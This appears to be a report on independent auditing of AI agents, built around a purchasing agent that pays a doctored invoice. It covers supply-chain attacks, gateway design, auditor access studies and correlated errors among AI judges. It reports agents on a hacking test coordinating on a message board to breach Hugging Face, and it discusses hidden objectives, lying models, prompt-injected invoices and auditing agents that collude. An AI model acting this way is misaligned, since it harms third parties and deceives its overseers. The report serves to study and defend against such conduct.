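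LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM itself told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC.

The download counts also differ. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an early count of over 40,000, while PyPI later reported over 119,000. The lower count averages about 1,000 downloads a minute over 40 minutes, and the higher one about 780 a minute over PyPI's longer period. These rates are similar, so most of the gap between the counts probably comes from the disagreement over the length of the period. Neither count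 measures the number of victims, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

The figure of 2,500 organisations hit by the attack, which many reports repeat, comes from CloudSEK, a security firm that obtained files the attackers had collected. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) calls it potential exposure and warns against treating it as confirmed compromise. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated database entry, omits the warning and describes 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines as "impacted".

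The second number is also misleading. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the figure counts captured files and theft events, and that it had not removed duplicates. Yet CloudSEK's own publications refer to 434,000 pipelines, the automated systems that companies use to build and release software. Another firm, Hudson Rock, counted 433,909 files, of which 118,829 came from build systems, and linked them to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

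Kurmi (2026) analysed CloudSEK's published data in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* and found a slightly lower total. Kurmi's figures cover 19 to 24 March, but the bad LiteLLM versions appeared only on 24 March. The totals therefore include organisations exposed through Trivy and other software, with no separate figure for LiteLLM.

Mercor, the recruiting company, is the only victim of the compromised LiteLLM versions named in the evidence. It said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, TechInformed reports. The Hacker News lists other victims of the wider campaign, including the European Commission, whose systems the attackers reached through Trivy. The evidence suggests that secrets from between 2,200 and 2,500 organisations may have leaked at some point in that campaign.

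LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October. In May, its staff had accidentally published a key to an internal tool. They noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key, and an attacker used it to take control of the company's code and publish another corrupted version. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, report that this version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and that copies packaged for servers stayed up for nearly an hour longer.

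LiteLLM normally required final approval from an account tied to a device in its office. It had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to speed up releases, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen account and approve it with another. LiteLLM's own systems then "built, signed and published" the bad version, as the company later put it. A customer who checked where the software came from would have correctly traced it to LiteLLM without learning that an attacker had released it.

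Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon logins. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. When Martin's article appeared five days later, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

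Customers could have avoided both attacks by waiting to install new versions, because the bad ones were gone within hours. PyPI suggests that programmers set their tools to ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that lets those through. Companies can also replace permanent keys with ones that expire quickly, which leaves a thief less time to use them.

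The company should also keep the login for the payment system in a separate payment gateway. If the gateway that handles the purchasing agent's model calls held that login too, somebody who broke in might be able to pay themselves.

Logs can leak keys too. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that under certain settings it had logged callers' keys in plain text, so anyone with access to the logs could copy them. A company should check that a gateway's logs contain no keys or passwords before giving its insurer or auditor access to them.

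### Failing open and failing closed

When the payment gateway breaks down, a company system that fails closed makes the purchasing agent wait, so work stops but no payment goes unrecorded. A system that fails open lets the agent send orders straight to the bank, so work continues but the payments bypass the company's rules and log.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices a year, arriving evenly day and night. About ten will arrive during the gateway's 9 hours of downtime. If the gateway fails closed, ten suppliers wait a few hours longer, which hardly matters when they have given the company 30 days to pay. If it fails open, the agent makes ten payments that nothing has checked. A criminal who knew that the gateway fails open could also attack it and then send the doctored invoice.

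Payments should therefore fail closed. An assistant that answers employees' questions about travel expenses could fail open, because a wrong answer does little harm and someone can correct it later. The company can choose separately for each tool.

A gateway can also fail in a way that is neither clearly open nor closed. The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage* describes how the same faulty file affected two generations of Cloudflare's software. The newer one returned errors to visitors. The older one let requests through but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Websites that blocked low scores turned away real people, while those that ignored the scores were unaffected. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a broken fraud filter that returns zero for every invoice. The company's payment rule has to specify whether a missing or suspicious score means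 "pay" or "hold".

Failing closed also pressures employees to work around the system. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies about who approved emergency changes to their networks, whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo these arrangements. A clerk facing an angry supplier might pay the invoice by hand on the bank's website, bypassing the system's rules and logs.

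The tianpan.co essay recommends preparing an official emergency route that calls the model provider directly, with keys kept outside the gateway, and testing it every quarter. This reopens the kind of bypass that companies close when they install a gateway. A cautious company could require two people to open the route, have it close automatically after a few hours, and use it to read invoices but not to pay them.

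When the gateway restarts, every application retries its waiting requests at once, so the essay suggests letting through a tenth of the traffic at first. Retried payments are more dangerous, because if the gateway crashed after sending an order to the bank but before recording the result, the agent might send the order again and pay a genuine supplier twice. The bank can reject the repeat if each payment keeps its own number on every attempt.

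### Logging beside the data path

A company can also keep its log outside the data path. The application sends a copy of each request, answer and payment order to a separate recorder without waiting for a reply, so the agent keeps working if the recorder breaks down.

A recorder like this can't stop a payment, so it would only log the false invoice's new account number as the money left. But its outages don't add to the agent's downtime. A recorder that works 99.9% of the time would miss about ten of the 10,000 invoices a year, and fewer if the application stored entries during an outage and sent them afterward. Numbering the entries in sequence would at least make any gap visible, which matters because a dishonest administrator could delete an entry and claim it was lost in an outage.

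The separate log is most useful when the gateway is still running but faulty. In the essay's example, a settings change swaps two providers' names. The gateway would keep answering normally but record the wrong provider every time, so an investigator might spend weeks questioning a company that never received the invoice. Comparing the gateway's log with the application's would reveal the mistake, provided the application took the provider's name from the answer and not from the gateway's settings.

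Keeping two logs means protecting two copies of every prompt, and a breach of either log exposes the prompts. For most companies, a second log is worth keeping for payments but not for every chat. With a payment gateway that fails closed and a recorder in a different cloud, the purchasing agent's company would have had a usable record of 20 October even if CloudTrail had a gap.

### Too few auditors

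Auditors can delay work for much longer than a gateway can. Schellman estimates that an AIUC-1 audit takes four to eight weeks, so a team working on one audit at a time could finish between 6 and 13 a year. Certifying 1,000 vendors every year would require between 77 and 154 such teams. The six AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors can also outbid a small software firm for the same specialists.

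Financial auditing shows what happens when few firms can do the work. Four firms audit nearly all of America's largest listed companies, down from five before Arthur Andersen collapsed. Conflicts of interest can leave a large company with fewer than four to choose from. With so few firms, regulators also become reluctant to punish an offender. In 2005, American prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million over illegal tax shelters without taking the firm to trial, and many commentators put this down to fear of leaving only three firms.

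Counting audit firms can also overstate how many independent checks there are, because their audits can fail together, like model providers that share a cloud. Every AIUC-1 audit relies on AIUC's own technical tests. If those tests left out invoices with altered bank details, every certified purchasing agent would have the same untested weakness, whichever firm signed the report.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found a similar dependence among public bodies that test AI. It studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by ten national AI safety institutes. In each joint exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but the published record doesn't show it running a model. African projects that designed their own tests but relied on others for computers,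 funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and covers research, not commercial audits, but a new audit firm would face the same difficulty, because even with good staff it could have to wait for a vendor to give it access.

Audits burden small companies most. The $15,000 that Delve first quoted DeepDelver for a SOC 2 report would be 3% of revenue for a software firm with annual sales of $500,000, and 0.03% for one with $50 million. The smaller firm also has fewer people to collect the evidence. Sharing an audit may be its best option, and European financial rules already allow this.

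### How the EU oversees critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It makes them responsible for the technology they rent. Their contracts for important functions must include a right to inspect the supplier, and they need a plan for leaving it. Several banks can send one team of auditors to a supplier they share, which saves money and scarce auditors' time.

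DORA also requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and make it available to its regulator. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets use these registers to identify suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. They consider how many important institutions rely on a supplier and how easily those institutions could replace it.

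The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, the same day as the Cloudflare outage. It named 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it.

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier on the list. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company that takes in €100 million a day could owe €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

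A supplier can refuse to follow the recommendations, but it must explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier. This threat is weakest against the suppliers banks depend on most, because a regulator can hardly order dozens of banks to leave a cloud provider that none of them can quickly replace.

DORA covers the bank and the insurer in the invoice case, but not the company that bought the purchasing agent, unless that company is also a financial firm. Nobody oversees the company's gateway on its behalf. It could still keep a register like a bank's, listing the clouds and networks behind each supplier, to see whether its backup model is likely to fail along with its main one.

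## How much access a checker needs

A model provider's engineers can inspect the model's internals, read its training data and rerun the false invoice case as often as they like. An outside auditor may get only a login, but is freer to report what it finds. The case for using outside auditors depends partly on how much they miss with less access.

Auditors usually ask for more access, and model providers resist because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. One compromise is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company and has broad access but is less independent than an outside auditor.

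People on both sides talk about black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means, so a contract that promises it could mean either of two things. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and tool calls without any view inside the model.

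### Trading access for queries

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from access, data and compute. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job of reaching a verdict from whatever the auditor can see.

The researchers varied how much of the model the probe could access. The lowest level gave it only the answer. The next gave it the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels gave it the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented computing power, and ran each combination 64 times.

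If an auditor with little access and many queries can do as well as one with much access and few queries, then auditors can trade access for queries. But extra queries can't replace access if they never improve the result.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated response | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor asks | How large is the difference between two groups' average predictions? | Does this response really belong to this query? | Did the model lie? |
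| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

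**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained the classifiers to have gaps of different sizes when making yes-or-no predictions from five numbers, one of which marked the group. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

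A difference in how an AI system treats two groups shows up in its outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. For example, an auditor might test whether a purchasing agent holds small suppliers' invoices more often than large suppliers'. If the agent holds about half of all invoices, a test with 50 invoices from each group estimates the difference with a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 1,250 from each group, the standard error falls to 2 points.

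In the manipulated-response test, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input that the classifier had put in the opposite class with about the same confidence. They scored each probe by the probability that it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

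Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Full access therefore brought the average to about 0.69, although that includes auditors limited to one query per model. Queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference.

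Queries can't replace access when the model's answer to one question is swapped for its answer to another, because the substituted answer is genuine. An enclave that signed each question together with its answer could expose the swap without giving the checker access to the model.

The language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

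Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for having no hidden layers, since 3,000 transcripts without any gave a score of 0.90 and 100 transcripts with one gave 0.92. Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score from 3,000 transcripts.

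How well extra data could substitute for access to a model's layers also depended on the model. Probes using only the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. On Mistral's model, extra data could make up for the missing layers.

These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and the score for one kind of lie was close to chance. Training on more data often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned features specific to one kind. An auditor who buys a lie detector should therefore ask which kinds of lie it was trained on.

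Two of the three studies used tiny classifiers trained for the purpose. Each had fewer than 900 parameters, judging by the layer sizes that Goyal and colleagues give, so the largest probe was more than 200 times bigger than the model it audited. No auditor will have that advantage over a commercial language model. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, and the study's contour charts show the best of 64 runs. The results are therefore more reliable on which resource matters for each question than on how much of it an auditor of the purchasing agent would need.

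### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the model's weights and training data led to the answer, while the team that could only query the model failed. This is good evidence that access can matter, but it comes from one model and four teams, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

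*AuditBench* tested the value of access on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits and trained not to confess it. In each run, an AI investigator questioned a model and made ten guesses about its habit. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished text for the audited model to continue, without examining its internals. They succeeded in 52% to 58% of runs. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models trained most strongly against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

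One of the model's habits was to give only positive feedback to researchers from one company, much as a purchasing agent might favour a particular supplier. It behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the habit, and tools that used the model's internals didn't help. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from that company. With this method, the investigator found the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

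The AuditBench investigators didn't have the training data, which may partly explain why access helped them less than it helped the teams in 2025. Auditors also need the skill to use whatever access they negotiate, and these investigators often failed to use good evidence. One tool showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed towards a habit of cheating on coding tests, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles.

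### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an outside team investigated a real incident, the breach of Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

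The team's access was very good in some ways. It received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI's customers don't get. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not this reasoning. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. It concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test and seemed mainly to want to learn how it was scored, not to steal the answers.

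OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set. METR says this additional access significantly changed the report. Under a contract that allowed only the original two days, the report would have been weaker.

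The investigators couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but couldn't rerun the model under different conditions to test their explanations of it.

The team also needed computing power. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and OpenAI raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team.

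OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls during editing. An investigator may want to be invited back even if it takes no fee.

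The seven questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, which may matter most to anyone seeking compensation. Outsiders depend largely on OpenAI for that information. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, before the July attack. OpenAI's technical report adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

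These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That claim favours OpenAI, and the METR inquiry had no mandate to check it. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

A fuller inquiry would cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

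### What the invoice investigator can find out

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case similar to the false invoice. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm establishes from its logs that the payment checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document alone doesn't explain the behaviour. The provider, which has the model and its training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator with only the outputs can show a harmful pattern but not its cause. The provider has also changed the model since the incident.

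The investigator in the invoice case would face a similar division.

| Question | Useful evidence | Is the model provider's help necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the earlier payment in the prompt? | The complete stored prompt | No, if the company or application vendor kept it |
| Was the bank-details rule on? | The payment gateway's log and settings | No |
| How often does the agent approve altered invoices? | Many test invoices | Only to keep the same model version available |
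| Does it favour one supplier? | Matched invoices that differ only in the supplier | Usually not, unless the favour depends on a hidden trigger |
| Which model version answered that day? | The provider's records or an attestation collected at the time | Yes, unless the company already has the attestation |
| What reasoning did the model write before approving? | The hidden reasoning | Yes |
| Did poisoned training data cause the approval? | The weights and training data | Yes |

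The insurer and the regulator can get most of what they want from the first two rows. They asked whether the payment checks were running and who let the software release funds, and they can find out both without inspecting the model itself. The company may need the lower rows if it wants compensation from the model provider. The weights and training data outlast most other evidence but usually stay with the provider, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out.

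### Rights to agree before anything goes wrong

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on their seven questions on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A company buying a purchasing agent can settle the checker's access earlier, when it signs the contract. It may find few examples to copy. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant private access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

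The contract should list each item of evidence instead of promising "reasonable access" or "grey-box access". For the purchasing agent, the list could include complete prompts, tool calls, the model version for every answer, and changes to settings. The contract should also specify whether an auditor may see the hidden reasoning and under what conditions.

The company could also set deadlines for its suppliers, requiring them to preserve the relevant records within a day of receiving notice of an incident and to keep the model version involved available for testing for a year. Under zero data retention, the supplier doesn't keep prompts, so the company would have to store its own copy of each one.

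An auditor also needs permission to test properly. *Expanding External Access* warns that query limits can prevent statistically reliable results, and that a product's safety filters can hide the model's capabilities. METR ran into both problems, and OpenAI had to raise the limit and switch off filters that were interfering with the analysis. The contract could allow enough queries to test thousands of doctored invoices, once with the normal filters and once without them. These tests should use a dummy payment tool.

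The auditor should be able to add questions as evidence emerges, including whether the supplier's safeguards worked. A supplier could still remove trade secrets from the published report, provided the auditor marked each cut and said whether it affected the conclusions. The insurer and the regulator could read the full version in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the supplier's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

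These rights must also cover the model provider. The company's contract is with the application vendor, which can't hand over reasoning or version records it has no right to obtain. The vendor would have to negotiate matching terms with its own suppliers, but could do so once for all its customers. European banks are further along because DORA already requires inspection rights in their contracts for important functions.

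A small company won't get everything on this list. It should put the complete prompt and the model version first, because both are easy to record at the time and may be impossible to recover later. A right to inspect the weights can come last, since it is hard to obtain and the investigator would rarely need it to explain a duplicate payment.

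## One test of independence applied to every candidate

An auditor could have every right on that list and still miss the fraud. It might work for the vendor, run the same model as the purchasing agent and overlook the same invoice, or read a log that somebody had already rewritten. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the system it examines, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

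### The three scales

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
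| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most the same cloud | Signed records in a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | A body that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI model in common, a fixed check that outsiders can repeat, and a separate route to the data | Records from an attested enclave, or a cryptographic proof |

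Each step up the evidence scale protects against a more powerful cheater, starting with the agent, then an operator or provider that edits the log later, and finally a provider that invents an entry before logging it. The grade depends on the weakest record behind the opinion, so a witnessed payment log does little to raise it if the auditor has only the vendor's word for the model version.

An auditor scores at most 1 for shared components if either side won't disclose what it runs, because "unknown is not independent". A person who repeats a check by hand shares no components with an AI agent, so they score 3 for that check.

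Ghanem and Al-Bander give a 3 on the control scale to the EU's notified bodies, the organisations that assess some high-risk AI systems before sale. That looks generous, because the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* let the provider choose any notified body, except for systems meant for EU institutions or for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Gujarat's factories also chose their auditors. A notified body that the provider picks fits the description of grade 2 better.

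### Why the lowest grade counts

A company that wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor it controls will sign anything, and an honest auditor will sign a false conclusion if the logs support it. Suppose a regulator appointed an auditor with full legal powers, which would score 3 for control, but the auditor ran the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account of what it did. The audit would score 0. Averaging the scores would give it 1, even though the audit could find almost nothing the agent had missed.

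A 2 on one scale isn't necessarily worth a 2 on another, because each scale only ranks its own levels. If the rubric gave an outside firm paid by the client the same 1 for control as an internal team, an audit by that firm that had scored 2 on every scale would drop to 1 overall, even though the audit itself hadn't changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede this and want auditors to publish all three grades, with the lowest as a summary.

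Separate grades have a precedent in how NIST, the US standards institute, rates systems for proving identity online. It used to give each system a single level of assurance, but replaced this with separate levels for checking who someone is, logging them in, and passing the result to other services. NIST says this lets agencies combine levels to suit their own risks.

### Nine judges who count as about two

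Two auditors who always make the same mistakes give only one opinion between them. A formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the auditors always err together. With nine auditors and a correlation of 0.44, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.

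The nine come from an experiment with AI judges, which are models that grade text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander got a correlation of 0.44 by working backwards from the rounded figure of two votes.

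Adding more judges would hardly help, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At Kohli's correlation, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Buying models from different vendors may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Among the study's six leading models, those from different providers shared errors about as much (0.42) as Google's Gemini models did with one another (0.40).

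In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, the model family mattered more. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Even so, the study's 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

These results cast some doubt on grade 2 for shared components, which an auditor can earn by using another vendor's model and tools. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small ones that anyone can download, with a correlation of 0.07. An auditor might therefore gain more independence by adding a weaker model than another leading one. The answers won't necessarily improve, since a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone.

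Suppose the purchasing agent misses 10% of doctored invoices, and so does the auditor's model. If their errors were independent, 1% of them would get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, about 5% would, so the auditor would catch only about half of what the agent missed. This is a rough estimate, because all these experiments had models judge text rather than audit agents.

Engineers who design safety equipment face the same problem. Under the standard IEC 61508, they expect roughly 0.5% to 5% of failures to have a common cause when a system combines different kinds of programmable electronics. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer that the figure for Kohli's judges could be as high as 46%, so they reserve grade 3 for audits that also include a fixed check, such as a rule that compares each account number with the one on file. Persuasive wording in an invoice can't change the result of such a rule.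 But if the rule gets invoices through the same connector as the agent, and the connector cuts off the last page, both will miss whatever was on it.

### Four faults and three audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander examine four faults that an audit of the purchasing agent should find. They compare an agent that certifies its own work, an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family, and an outside firm that uses another vendor's model, a fixed rule and attested records.

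| Fault | Agent certifies itself (0, 0, 0) | Internal audit, same model family (1, 0, 1) | Outside firm, different components, attested records (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that stops the agent from flagging an invoice | Not found | Found only if the instruction doesn't fool the second agent too | Good chance |
| A duplicate invoice has altered bank details | Found only if the agent notices | Found only if the second agent notices | Found by the fixed rule |
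| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | Not found | Not found | Found by comparing the log with the witnesses' copies of its root |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate to hide a finding | No second agent to cooperate with | Not found | The audit removes the shared vendor and tools they would use |

The numbers in brackets are the grades for control, components and evidence. The internal audit gets 0 overall, the same as no audit, no matter how diligent the team is. The model it uses is likely to fail on the same inputs as the agent, and an operator could have rewritten the logs it checks.

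Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault the agent had missed. They calculated these percentages from assumed inputs, without running the audits on a real agent, and they warn against quoting them as detection rates for any real system.

| Audit | Grades | Mean over the four faults | Lowest for any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
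| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident log | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal audit, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Any audit with 2 on every scale | 2, 2, 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

For most faults, an auditor's score is the chance that it catches the fault times the chance that it reports what it caught. The paper assumes that an internal team reports 60% of its findings and an outside firm 90%. From an assumed overlap in errors, it derives a 9.9% chance that a second agent from the same family catches what the first agent missed. The internal team therefore scores 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, for both the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice. It scores zero for the other two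 faults, which the paper assumes leave no trace in an ordinary provider log, so its average across the four is 3.0%.

The outside firm's 29.2% comes mostly from its 90% chance of exposing the rewritten log, which the tamper-evident log makes detectable whatever model the auditor uses. The firm has only an 8.9% chance of exposing each of the other faults. On these assumptions, a company that hired an outside firm without asking which model it ran would have less than a one-in-ten chance of learning about the duplicate invoice.

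The figures change a lot under other reasonable assumptions. The internal team's 5.9% could be as low as 2.0% or as high as 15.7%. If the mix of models used by the outside firm with different components is no more independent than Kohli's panel, the firm's figure drops from 77.3% to 45.8% on the hidden instruction and the secret cooperation, and its mean drops from 83.7% to about 68%. The calculation also leaves out any checks the human auditors do themselves. It ignores false alarms too, so an auditor who flagged every payment would score very well.

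The results illustrate why the scales are hard to compare. The internal team with different components and attested records gets only 1 overall, but its lowest score is better than that of an audit with 2 on every scale. Across all 64 possible combinations, taking the lowest grade gave an audit more credit than the calculation did in 26.6% of cases, compared with 92.2% for averaging the three grades and 15.6% for multiplying them. However, multiplying gave an audit less credit than the calculation more often than taking the lowest did. Taking the lowest is therefore defensible, though not the only correct rule, and its main advantage is that a buyer can see which weakness to fix.

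### Grades for the candidates

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade only audits, so the supplier grades below are an application of their rubric and not their findings. A reasonable reader could move several of the grades by one. They are based on the assumptions that each candidate does its usual job and that the insurer wants a check on both the purchasing agent and the company's payment rules.

| Candidate | Control | Components | Evidence | Overall |
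|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloud hosting another firm's agent | 2, or 0 for its own filters | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Independent gateway | 2, or 0 for its own filters | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Chip maker | None | None | 3 | None alone |
| Independent auditor | 2 | 0 to 3, depending on its tools | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Witnessed log | None | None | 2 | None alone |

**The AI vendor** reviews its own product. A separate internal audit team would raise its control grade to 1, the highest any internal arrangement can reach. The vendor could improve more on the other scales if that team used a competitor's model and a fixed rule, and if outside witnesses signed the vendor's logs. Anthropic has gone part of the way with its log of staff access to customer data. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, a beta feature lets customers verify that log on their own computers, but the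 log doesn't record what their agents did.

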